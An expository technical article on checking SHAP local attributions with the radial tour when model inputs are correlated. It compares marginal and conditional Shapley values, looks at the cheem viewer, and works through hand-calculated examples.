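# Using the radial tour to check local linear attributions when input features are correlated

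## Local attributions and what correlated inputs do to them

A local attribution is a list of numbers, one per input, that measure how much each input contributed to a single prediction of a statistical model. Analysts compute attributions for models too complicated to understand from their parameters. Attributions are hard to interpret when the inputs are correlated, as height and weight are, because the credit for a prediction could go to either input. Spyrison, Cook and Biecek (2022) proposed a visual check in *Exploring Local Explanations of Nonlinear Models Using Animated Linear Projections*. They project the data onto the direction given by the attribution and animate the picture while the weight of one input grows or shrinks. Whether this animation can show that an attribution is wrong depends on what "wrong" means, and it can mean several things when inputs are correlated.

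### Shapley values

A linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, hardly needs an attribution method, since each input has one coefficient that describes its whole role. Random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, and neural networks have no such coefficients. They are black-box models. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, anyone can enter inputs and get a prediction, but the model performs too many operations in between for anyone to explain the prediction from its parameters.

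Even for a linear model, an attribution needs a baseline to compare the input with. The product $\beta_i x_i$, which looks like a natural measure of what input $i$ contributed, implicitly uses zero as the baseline. Chen, Covert and colleagues give an example with gender as an input. Being male gets an attribution of zero if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, although the models for the two codings make the same predictions for everybody.

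The usual remedy is to compare with the average prediction and to divide the difference among the inputs by a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to share out what a group earns together. Imagine a company whose profit on a given day, $v(S)$, depends on the set $S$ of employees who come to work. The Shapley value of employee $i$ is the average amount by which the profit rises when $i$ joins those already present:

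$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ employees. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, so the sum is an average over orders. For a prediction, the inputs take the place of the employees, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The same model is used for every $S$. An input's SHAP value is a local attribution of this kind, equal to the input's average effect on the prediction over all orders in which the inputs can be revealed. The SHAP values of one observation add up to its prediction minus the average prediction.

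An example with two inputs shows how the rule works. Let the model be $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, where the inputs are independent and each has mean zero. For an observation with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the prediction is 7. With nothing revealed, the expected prediction is 0. Revealing $x_1$ raises it to 3, and then revealing $x_2$ raises it to 7. In the opposite order, it goes from 0 to 4 to 7. In both orders $x_1$ adds 3 and $x_2$ adds 4, so these are the SHAP values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for a linear model with independent inputs as $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the mean of input $i$.

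The order matters when the inputs interact. If we add the product $x_1x_2$ to the model, the prediction becomes 9. Now $x_1$ adds 3 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, and $x_2$ likewise adds 4 or 6. The averages, 4 and 5, are the SHAP values, and they again add up to the prediction.

### Two ways to fill in what is unknown

The phrase "the prediction to expect when only the inputs in $S$ are known" hides a choice. A model cannot run on half its inputs, so something has to stand in for the others. Marginal Shapley values, also called interventional, fill in the unrevealed inputs from the data without regard to the revealed ones. Conditional Shapley values fill them in with values that are likely given the revealed ones. In symbols, with $\bar S$ for the unrevealed inputs,

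$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The two coincide when the inputs are independent. Fixing some inputs then leaves the distribution of the rest unchanged, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains, so the values that are likely given the revealed inputs are the same as those that are likely in general.

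*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of how much the two versions can differ. Two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The model is $f = x_1$, so it does not depend on $x_2$. At the observation $(1,1)$, the prediction is 1, which is ½ above the average. Under the marginal version, revealing $x_2$ never changes the expected prediction, so the values are ½ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Under the conditional version, learning that $x_2 = 1$ also tells us that $x_1 = 1$, so whichever input is revealed first receives the full ½. Averaging over the two orders gives each input ¼.

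Weaker correlation has a milder effect of the same kind. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated three normally distributed inputs and explained the prediction of $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$. With independent inputs, the marginal and conditional values are both 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, with all means zero and all variances one, the marginal values stay the same, but the conditional values for $x_2$ and $x_3$ become $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. Both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches one, although the coefficients are still 2 and 3.

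The marginal version is also easier to compute, because a program can copy the missing values from other rows of the data. The conditional version needs the distribution of every set of inputs given every other, which analysts usually don't know. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet. A dataset may contain only one person of exactly that height, which leaves a single person to average over. Analysts therefore have to estimate the distributions with another model, which adds its own errors.

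Researchers still disagree about which version is right, and values labeled "SHAP" may be either. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used method for tree-based models, default to the marginal version. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

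### Three senses of "misleading"

Correlated inputs can make an attribution misleading in three ways. The attribution can be wrong about what the model computes, it can describe the model correctly but on input combinations that never occur, or it can describe the model correctly when the model is wrong about the world. A check that detects one of these problems may be useless for detecting another.

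An attribution is faithful if it correctly describes what the fitted model does, whether or not the model is right about the world. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, the conditional value of ¼ for $x_2$ is not faithful, because the model does not use $x_2$. The value does correctly measure how much knowing $x_2$ helps in guessing the prediction, but it is a mistake to read it as evidence that the model depends on $x_2$.

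The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues used health survey records of 25,535 people to fit a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model, so its marginal values were zero. But when they included it among the inputs to explain, the conditional values gave it a share of the credit, and the shares of the other inputs shrank. An analyst looking for hidden reliance on a sensitive characteristic might welcome that result, but one who wants to know which inputs the model uses would draw a false conclusion from it.

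Marginal values avoid this fault, but they require the model's predictions at points where no data lie, because they combine the revealed inputs with values from other rows. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with a scatterplot of two correlated inputs. The data form a narrow cloud, and many of the points that the marginal calculation needs fall well outside it. A fitted model had little or no training data there, so it has to extrapolate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that attributions based on impossible combinations of inputs may mislead when the inputs are highly correlated.

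Those points can account for the whole difference between two models' attributions. In the earlier example with two inputs that are always equal, a second model, $g = x_1x_2$, agrees with $f = x_1$ on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the only combinations that occur. Yet the marginal values at $(1,1)$ are ½ and 0 for $f$, and ¼ and ¼ for $g$. They differ only because $f$ gives 1 and $g$ gives 0 at $(1,0)$, which never occurs. Both attributions are faithful, but no amount of data could tell the two models apart, so the difference between the attributions is irrelevant to someone who cares only about cases that can arise.

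*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a less artificial case, in which an analyst adds the product $x_3 = x_1x_2$ to the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, as analysts often do. Any marginal calculation that fixes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and draws $x_3$ independently of them will almost certainly produce inputs that violate this equation. "Correlated" is a slightly loose word for the problem, because dependence of any form can cause it and may not show up in a table of correlations. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean zero, $x_3$ has zero correlation with each of them, although the two together determine it completely.

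Kumar and colleagues also report that the gap can be exploited. Slack and others built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones used to compute the attribution, so the explanation makes them look fair.

The remaining sense concerns the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues used measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to exactly zero and tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group. Marginal values describe such a model faithfully, so the genes it dropped get a value of zero, even if one of them drives the response and the gene it kept only varies with it. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the true 40 at every position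 in the list than ranking them by marginal values, though both rankings beat chance.

So the version that was unfaithful to the model in the mortality survey was more useful here, because the question was now about the biology rather than the model. The researchers also tried changing the model to an Elastic Net, whose penalty lets correlated genes share the weight. Marginal values that are faithful to this model therefore divide the credit among those genes too. Sarpong and Commey list confusing attribution with cause among the main sources of misreading where the stakes are high.

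### From rotating point clouds to the radial tour

Tours predate local attributions. They are built from projections, which are views of many-variable data along one or two weighted sums of the variables. The weights form the basis. With a single sum, the squares of the weights must add up to one. For example, 0.6 times bill length plus 0.8 times flipper length gives each penguin in a dataset a position on a line. With two sums, the result is a scatterplot, and the two lists of weights must also be at right angles to each other. Like the shadow of a solid object, a single projection can hide most of the shape. *A Review of the State-of-the-Art on Tours for Dynamic Visualization* (Lee, Cook and colleagues, 2021) describes a tour as an animation of many projections, with small changes from each to the next so that the viewer can follow individual points.

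An early system for this was PRIM-9 (picturing, rotation, isolation and masking), built at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center for data with up to nine variables. In *PRIM-9*, Fisherkeller, Friedman and Tukey (1974) describe how the operator used push buttons to step through the 36 pairs of axes and held down another button to rotate a hidden axis into view. The rotation sped up while the button was down and reversed at the next press, so the operator could overshoot an interesting view and then return to it slowly. During the rotation, points at different depths moved across the screen at different speeds, which made the display look three-dimensional.

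Nobody can steer by hand through every possible view, so *The Grand Tour* (Asimov, 1983; journal version 1985) introduced an algorithm to choose the views. The grand tour is a sequence of two-dimensional projections that comes arbitrarily close to every possible one if it runs long enough. However, viewers cannot steer it, so if they notice two clusters, they cannot investigate which variable separates them. *Manual controls for high-dimensional data projections* (Cook and Buja, 1997) restored control in a more useful form, the manual tour, in which the user picks one variable and changes its contribution to the view.

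Spyrison and Cook's (2020) software package *spinifex* provides one form of manual control, the radial tour, as a ready-made animation. A radial tour increases or decreases the chosen variable's weight along its original direction and adjusts the other weights to keep the basis valid. Their example uses six measurements from each of 74 flea beetles of three species. The starting view shows three separate clusters, but two of them overlap when the measurement aede2 is removed from the projection. Spyrison and Cook infer that aede2 is important for telling those two species apart. More recently, *dtour* (2026) combines grand, guided and manual tours in one interface that can handle a million points.

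The 2022 proposal applies the beetle reasoning to attributions. Spyrison and colleagues argue that attributions tend to handle association between inputs poorly, that SHAP values "can be misleading", and that a radial tour starting from the SHAP values can help assess them. They provide an R package, cheem, and published the journal version in *Computational Statistics* in 2025. They don't specify which sense of "misleading" they mean. The step from beetles to attributions is also larger than it looks, because the beetle question was about clusters in the data, which the projection displayed, whereas a faithful attribution describes a fitted model, whose formula the projection doesn't display. A projection of the observations also has no points at combinations of inputs that never occur, which is exactly where $f$ and $g$ differ.

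## How the radial tour displays an attribution

To start a radial tour from an attribution, an analyst needs the data, the attribution and a choice of which input's weight to vary. The animation uses the observed data and the predictions and attributions already computed, so it does not need to run the model again.

### From attribution to animation

The analyst first fits a model and computes an attribution for every observation in the training data. The inputs then need a common scale, because otherwise a penguin's body mass in grams would dominate its bill length in millimeters. Spyrison and colleagues subtract each input's mean and divide by its standard deviation, but only for the display, after the model and the attributions are finished. Their code also rescales each input to run from 0 to 1, so the inputs have equal ranges but only roughly equal spreads.

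The attribution of the primary observation, the one under examination, becomes a direction when its SHAP values are scaled so that their squares add up to one. If the values are 3, 3.2 and 2.4, their squares add up to 25, so dividing each value by 5 gives the weights 0.6, 0.64 and 0.48. SHAP values of 0.3, 0.32 and 0.24 would give the same weights, because the scaling preserves the proportions between the inputs' contributions but discards how far the prediction lies from the average.

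The attribution projection places every observation at the weighted sum of its standardized inputs. With weights of 0.6, 0.64 and 0.48, an observation with the standardized values 0.5, 2 and 1 lands at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 2 + 0.48 × 1 = 2.06. All observations get the same weights, although the weights describe the prediction for only one of them.

The radial tour then varies one weight. The squares must still add up to one, so the other weights have to change as well, and they do so in proportion. Let $a_m$ be the starting weight of the chosen input and $c$ its new weight. The squares of the other weights added up to $1-a_m^2$ and must now add up to $1-c^2$, which gives the rule

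$$a_m' = c, \qquad a_j' = a_j\,\sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-a_m^2}} \quad \text{for } j \neq m.$$

Removing the first input from the example means setting $c = 0$. The factor is then $\sqrt{1/0.64} = 1.25$, and (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) becomes (0, 0.8, 0.6). A few frames of the tour show where the observation at (0.5, 2, 1) goes:

| Weight of input 1 | Weight of input 2 | Weight of input 3 | Position of the observation |
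|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.6 (start) | 0.64 | 0.48 | 2.06 |
| 0.28 | 0.768 | 0.576 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.20 |

At the start, input 1 adds 0.3 to the observation's position. Yet removing it moves the observation to the right, from 2.06 to 2.20, because the other two weights grow by a quarter. Removing an input always enlarges the remaining weights, for any model, by a factor that depends only on the weight removed. Removing a weight of 0.1 enlarges the others by half a percent, while removing a weight of 0.9 more than doubles them. Some of the movement in any radial tour therefore comes from this rescaling, and an analyst who credits all of it to the removed input will overrate that input's role.

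Geometrically, the rule is a rotation. An earlier chapter of Spyrison's thesis, *A User-Controlled Manual Tour for Animated Linear Projections*, compares the chosen variable's axis to a lever fixed at the origin that swings into and out of the projection. With a single weighted sum, the weight $a_m$ is the cosine of the angle between the axis and the projection, and the other weights have a combined length equal to the sine. The tour changes this angle in equal steps until only the chosen variable contributes to the projection, then until its weight is zero, and finally returns to the start. The package's default step is 0.15 radians, about 9 degrees, so the full tour takes about 21 steps. At the six frames per second used in the tutorial code, *getting started with cheem*, it lasts less than four seconds. The weight never changes sign, because a radial tour varies only the size of a contribution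 and not its direction.

Laa, Aumann and colleagues (2022), in *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours*, replaced the rotation with a simpler method. The older method for a scatterplot first builds a three-dimensional space around the projection, which complicates the algorithm and makes it hard to extend to projections with more dimensions. Laa and colleagues overwrite the chosen variable's row in the table of weights and then orthonormalize the table, which restores the lengths and right angles that a valid basis must have. When the projection is a single weighted sum, this amounts to dividing the weights by the length of their vector.

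The drawback is that the variable doesn't get exactly the weight the user asked for. If the user changes 0.6 to 0.8 in the example, the list (0.8, 0.64, 0.48) has length 1.13, and dividing by that length gives (0.71, 0.57, 0.42). Laa and colleagues consider such deviations mostly imperceptible when the user drags the weight in small steps, and they describe corrections for anyone who wants the exact value. The two methods agree on full removal, since (0, 0.64, 0.48) divided by its length is again (0, 0.8, 0.6). Because both methods keep the other weights in proportion, they pass through the same projections before that point, though at different speeds.

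### The cheem viewer

The cheem package puts the tour inside an interactive application with two parts. One part, the global view, helps the analyst choose which observations to examine. Its first plot shows the observations on the first two principal components of the inputs, which are the uncorrelated weighted sums that vary most across observations. The plot next to it does the same for the observations' SHAP values. A third plot shows observed responses against predicted ones. When the analyst selects points in one plot, the application highlights them in the others and lists them in a table.

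For classification, the viewer circles misclassified observations in red. For regression, the analyst can color the points by their residual (the prediction error), by how unusual their inputs are, or by how strongly each observation's attribution projection correlates with the response. Two principal components can't show all the structure in nine or ten inputs, as Spyrison and colleagues acknowledge, but the analyst uses the global view mainly to pick observations. They advise choosing a primary observation that the model predicts badly and a comparison observation with similar inputs that it predicts well.

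The other part of the viewer shows the tour. A parallel coordinate plot on one side has a row for each input and a line for each observation that connects its weights from row to row. The viewer scales every attribution to length one, so the analyst can compare how different observations divide the credit. A dashed line marks the primary observation, and a dotted line marks the comparison observation. Bars drawn over the lines show the weights in the current frame of the tour. By default, the viewer varies the input on which the scaled attributions of the two observations differ most. The *cheem* package's page on CRAN, the public archive of R software, describes this procedure as a test of the explanation.

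The projected data appear on the other side. For classification, the viewer draws a smooth density curve for each predicted class, which is high where many members of that class lie, and marks the primary and comparison observations with vertical lines. For regression, it draws scatterplots with the projection on the horizontal axis and either the observed response or the residual on the vertical axis.

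Spyrison and colleagues give rules for reading these plots. In a density plot, if the classes move closer together as an input's weight shrinks, the input is important for separating them. In a scatterplot, if a relationship weakens as the weight shrinks, the input is important for predicting the response accurately. The more the primary observation moves as the weight changes, the more sensitive its prediction is to the input.

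The rules about classes and relationships continue the reasoning from the flea beetles. In *Visually exploring local explanations to understand complex machine learning models*, Cook illustrates the rule about classes with penguins. A random forest scores how important each of four body measurements is for recognizing each species, and Cook uses the Gentoo scores as weights. When the weight of bill depth falls to zero, the gap between the Gentoo penguins and the other two species narrows, so Cook calls bill depth very important. Removing the small contribution of bill length leaves the gap unchanged, so the projection doesn't need it. These conclusions are about how the species separate along a given direction, which the projection shows. The rule about the primary observation, however, uses a point's position in a projection to draw a conclusion about the model's prediction.

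Most of the computing time goes into the attributions. Spyrison and colleagues timed the preparation for 5,000 observations of nine inputs on a laptop, without parallel processing. Fitting a random forest of 125 trees took 2.5 seconds, and the principal components and summary statistics took 2.8 seconds. The SHAP values took 270 seconds, or 54 milliseconds per attribution, even with TreeSHAP, which they chose for its speed. General-purpose methods can be much slower. *Interactively Explore Local Explanations with the Radial Tour* (Spyrison, 2025), the manual for version 0.4.2 of the package, reports 30 to 40 seconds for a support vector machine classifier on 88 chocolates with ten inputs. At that rate, 5,000 observations would take about half an hour.

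The tour needs only one attribution, or two if the viewer is to choose which input to vary. The thousands of others provide context in the global view and the parallel coordinate plot. An analyst who already knows which observation to examine could skip computing nearly all of them, but would not see whether that observation's attribution is unusual.

### The model does not run again

Spyrison and colleagues write that altering a contribution in the radial tour shows "how the predicted value might change". They also compare the method to a ceteris paribus profile, a plot made by changing one input of an observation, holding the others constant and computing a new prediction each time. But the radial tour's standard display involves no new predictions. According to Spyrison, the function that prepares the data for the viewer takes the inputs, the response, the attributions and the predictions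 already computed. It doesn't take the model, so the viewer can't compute predictions for changed inputs.

The thing that changes is the horizontal position, and it follows from the rule for the weights. If an observation starts at position $y$ and its standardized value on the chosen input is $x_m$, it moves to

$$y(c) = c\,x_m + \sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-a_m^2}}\;(y - a_m x_m).$$

The fitted model $f$ does not appear in this formula. It affects the display through the starting weights and, in a density plot, through the predicted classes, which stay the same throughout the tour. In a regression scatterplot of the observed response, the model affects the display only through the starting weights, because the heights of the points come from the data. Two models with the same attribution for the primary observation therefore produce the same animation, however much their predictions differ. The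 two models would look different in a residual plot, but only because of their errors on the observed data.

As a result, an analyst cannot use the display to check directly whether an attribution is faithful to the model. In the earlier example, the two inputs are always equal and the models are $f = x_1$ and $g = x_1x_2$. The models' marginal SHAP values at (1,1) differ, and after scaling they give the projections $x_1$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. On the observed data, where $x_2$ equals $x_1$, the second projection is the first stretched by a factor of 1.41, so the pattern of points would be the same if an analyst swapped the two attributions by mistake.

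The function also works with any attribution, so the analyst must keep track of whether the numbers are marginal or conditional Shapley values. A different display could include the model by replacing the observed data with a projected prediction grid, which consists of simulated input points labeled with the model's predictions.

### Contributions and slopes

The rule about the primary observation would make more sense if the attribution projection behaved like the model near that observation. Spyrison and colleagues suggest that it does, writing that the projection can be interpreted much like the predicted value and "can be viewed as a local linear approximation" when the model is nonlinear. The weights of a local linear approximation are ordinarily slopes, which measure how fast the prediction changes as each input changes, but SHAP values are contributions. In a linear model, the slope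 for input $i$ is $\beta_i$, whereas its marginal SHAP value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which also depends on how far the input's value is from its mean.

The difference can be drastic. Let the model be $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs have mean zero, and take the observation (2, −2). The marginal attribution is (2, −2), because $x_1$ raises the prediction by 2 and $x_2$ lowers it by 2. This is a faithful account of why the prediction is exactly average. Scaled to length one, it gives the projection $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Apart from the constant $\sqrt{2}$, the covariance of this projection with the model's prediction is

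$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1 - x_2,\; x_1 + x_2) = \mathrm{Var}(x_1) - \mathrm{Var}(x_2).$$

If the inputs have equal variances, the covariance is zero, however strongly the inputs correlate. The variances will often be nearly equal because the viewer puts the inputs on a common scale.

Even if the model predicts the response perfectly, the scatterplot of the response against the attribution projection then shows no linear trend. The primary observation lies at 2.83, far to the right, although its prediction is average. When the tour reduces the weight of $x_2$ to zero, only $x_1$ is left, and $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.71 with the response if the two inputs are uncorrelated. The relationship becomes stronger as $x_2$ is removed, so by the rule for scatterplots $x_2$ looks dispensable, even though the model depends on it exactly as much as on $x_1$. The tour never reaches the projection that matches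 the model, which has two equal positive weights, because the weight of $x_2$ starts out negative and can't change sign. An analyst who rejected the attribution because of this picture would be making a mistake.

The axis can also run in the wrong direction. At (−1, −1), the same model has the faithful attribution (−1, −1), so the projection is $-(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which orders the observations perfectly from highest prediction to lowest. The primary observation has one of the lowest predictions but appears on the right, so anyone who reads the horizontal axis as a predicted value will take it for one of the highest. Cook ran into a related problem with the penguins. The importance scores from a random forest have no signs, so Cook flipped the sign of bill depth by hand to get a useful projection. SHAP values do have signs, but these show whether an input raised or lowered the prediction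 of one observation, not whether larger values of the input raise it.

For $f = x_1 + x_2$, the contributions and the slopes point in the same direction only if the observation is above the mean by the same amount on both inputs, as (2, 2) is. The model is linear, so curvature doesn't cause the mismatch, and restricting the analysis to a small neighborhood of the observation wouldn't remove it.

In Spyrison's thesis, the chapter *Exploring Local Explanations of Nonlinear Models Using the Radial tour* explains that the attribution projection accounts for the difference between the mean response and the observation's prediction. It warns that the projection doesn't indicate the local shape of the model surface and is not a tangent to it. Yet the chapter's instructions for regression contain the same sentence about a local linear approximation as the paper, which doesn't include the warning.

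Both statements can be true, but only if "linear" refers to different things. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) describes SHAP as a linear approximation over switches that mark each input as present or absent, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook treatment, describes it in the same way. With $z_i = 1$ when input $i$ is present and $z_i = 0$ when it is absent, the approximation is

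$$\eta(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_d z_d,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average prediction. At (2, −2) this becomes $2z_1 - 2z_2$, which is exactly right for all four settings of the switches. With only $x_1$ present, for example, the formula gives 2, and so does the model when $x_2$ is at its mean of zero. The attribution projection puts the values of the inputs where the switches should be. The resulting function, $2x_1 - 2x_2$ before scaling, equals 8 at the primary observation, where the model predicts 0.

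Other papers make the same distinction. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that a SHAP value measures a height rather than a gradient, and that tests which treat it like a gradient are ill-posed. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) contrasts SHAP, which assumes nothing about the model's shape, with methods that fit a tangent line and so assume the model is roughly linear near the observation. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) evaluates sensitivity methods alongside attribution methods, and describes SHAP as a method with an explicit baseline. The thesis's warning is therefore correct, and following the instruction to read the projection like a predicted value is unsafe without checking that the two agree. For regression, the viewer allows one such check, which is to color the global view by the correlation between attribution projection and response. This would show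 a value near 0 for (2, −2) and near −1 for (−1, −1). The check can't establish whether the attribution is wrong, but it shows that the horizontal axis is not a substitute for the prediction.

### Starting the tour from slopes

Spyrison and colleagues say that their approach works with any attribution method, so an analyst could start from slopes instead. The best-known candidate is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which generates points around the observation, computes the model's predictions at those points, and fits a simple linear model to the results. If this linear model uses the numerical values of the inputs, its coefficients are slopes. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, they are (1, 1) at every observation, and the projection reproduces the model's predictions up to scale. Removing either input then weakens the relationship, as the reading rule requires, so the false alarm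 at (2, −2) disappears.

Some versions of LIME work differently. The formula in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* is linear in simplified inputs, which may be switches like those in SHAP. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* mentions a weighting scheme for tabular data that gives a generated point more weight when it keeps more inputs from the original observation. Coefficients for keeping or replacing an input are again contributions. If a replaced input takes its mean, the coefficients at (2, −2) are 2 and −2, and the same problem occurs. An analyst has to know which version the software computes before using its output as a projection.

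True slopes also have faults. A random forest's prediction is constant between the points where its trees split, so its exact slope is zero almost everywhere. LIME avoids this by averaging over a neighborhood, but its result depends on the neighborhood's width. *InstaSHAP* notes that plain gradients ignore the statistical structure of the data and can suffer from "shattering", where the gradient of a deep neural network changes erratically between neighboring points. LIME also has trouble when two inputs are correlated. If it generates points independently of the correlation, it evaluates the model at combinations that never occur, and if it respects a strong correlation, the linear fit can hardly separate the two inputs' effects. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, report that neither LIME nor local Shapley values reliably detect which inputs matter locally, even with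 exact computation and independent inputs.

A slope can also miss an effect that a contribution captures. For example, the slope of $f = x_1^2 + x_2$ at the observation (0, 1) is (0, 1), which suggests that $x_1$ is irrelevant. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, the SHAP values are −1 and 1. The average of $x_1^2$ is 1 but its value here is 0, so $x_1$ lowers this prediction by as much as $x_2$ raises it. The SHAP values therefore better explain why the prediction isn't higher.

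Slopes are also poorly suited to comparing two observations in the viewer. In a linear model, all observations have the same slopes, so the primary and comparison observations have identical attributions, which leaves no difference for the default rule to use when choosing which input to vary. The tour would then show how the model uses its inputs in general, but not why it predicted one observation badly and the other well.

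## A constructed model with two correlated inputs

A radial tour's ability to expose a wrong attribution can be tested by starting it from an attribution with a known error. This requires a model simple enough to work out by hand, such as $f = x_1$, which has two inputs but uses only one. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.9. The primary observation is (2, 2), a fairly high but plausible pair of values, and its prediction is 2. This example, its variations and their numbers are original calculations, except where a source is named.

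### Credit for an input the model does not use

With two inputs there are four sets of revealed inputs, and the marginal and conditional versions disagree on the expected prediction for only one of them:

| Revealed inputs | Expected prediction, marginal | Expected prediction, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2 = 2$ | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

When only $x_2$ is revealed, the marginal version uses the overall mean of $x_1$, which is zero, and the conditional version uses its mean given $x_2 = 2$. For normal inputs on this scale, that mean is $\rho x_2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, or 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Averaging over the two orders of revealing gives

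$$\text{marginal:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(2-0) + \tfrac12(2-0) = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(2-2) = 0,$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(2-0) + \tfrac12(2-1.8) = 1.1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.8-0) + \tfrac12(2-2) = 0.9.$$

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* gives a general formula for linear models with two inputs of this kind. The conditional value of $x_1$ is $\beta_1x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2)$, and swapping the subscripts gives the value of $x_2$. With coefficients of 1 and 0, the formula gives the same 1.1 and 0.9.

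The marginal attribution (2, 0) is faithful. The conditional attribution gives $x_2$ 45 percent of the credit for a prediction that would be 2 at any value of $x_2$. The tour's starting weights are the conditional attribution scaled to length one, (0.77, 0.63).

### What the tour shows

In a regression scatterplot, the analyst watches whether the relationship between the projection and the response weakens as an input's weight shrinks. For a linear model, the strength of that relationship can be calculated without drawing anything. If two projections have the weights $a$ and $b$, their correlation is

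$$\mathrm{corr}(a^\top X,\; b^\top X) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the table of the inputs' variances and covariances. The prediction $f = x_1$ is itself a projection, with the weights (1, 0). At the start of the tour, the covariance in the numerator is 0.77 + 0.9 × 0.63 = 1.34. The variance of the attribution projection is 1 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.77 × 0.63 = 1.88, so the correlation is 1.34/√1.88 = 0.98. The other frames follow in the same way:

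| Data in the display | Start (0.77, 0.63) | $x_2$ removed | $x_1$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed data, inputs correlated at 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Independent inputs | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0 |

On the observed data, removing $x_1$ from the projection hardly changes the plot. Although $x_1$ is the only input the model uses, the projection is still strongly related to the model's predictions because $x_2$ rises and falls with $x_1$. The attribution is badly wrong, but projecting the data onto it ranks the observations almost exactly as the model does.

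A careful analyst might still notice that the points fall exactly on a straight line once $x_2$ is removed, but this happens only because the response has no noise. If the response is $x_1$ plus independent noise of variance one, the three correlations become 0.69, 0.71 and 0.64, and no frame shows a straight line. Removing $x_2$ then improves the correlation by about 0.01, which is too small to see in a scatterplot.

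The rule about the primary observation gives a worse result. The observation moves from 2.81 to 2.00 when either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is removed. Nearly all of this movement comes from the cloud of points narrowing. Measured in standard deviations of the projected data, the observation moves only from 2.05 to 2.00. An analyst who takes movement as a sign of sensitivity would still conclude that the prediction depends equally on both inputs.

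The error is obvious on independent inputs, where removing $x_2$ makes a loose relationship perfect and removing $x_1$ destroys it. A prediction grid that pairs every value of $x_1$ with every value of $x_2$ would produce this second row of the table, because the grid breaks the correlation between the inputs and labels each point with the model's output.

The formula explains the gap between the rows. When the inputs are independent and have equal variances, the correlation between two projections is the cosine of the angle between their weights, so $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are at right angles, have correlation zero. When the inputs are correlated, two very different sets of weights can put the observations in nearly the same order. An analyst can calculate both rows for any pair of projections before starting a tour. If the rows differ widely, the analyst can't tell from the observed data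 which input the prediction should be attributed to.

A stronger correlation between the inputs makes the attribution worse without making the error easier to see. As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1, the conditional attribution at (2, 2) shifts from (2, 0) to (1, 1). The correlation between its projection and the model's output falls from 1 to 0.71 on independent inputs, but never drops below 0.96 on the observed data.

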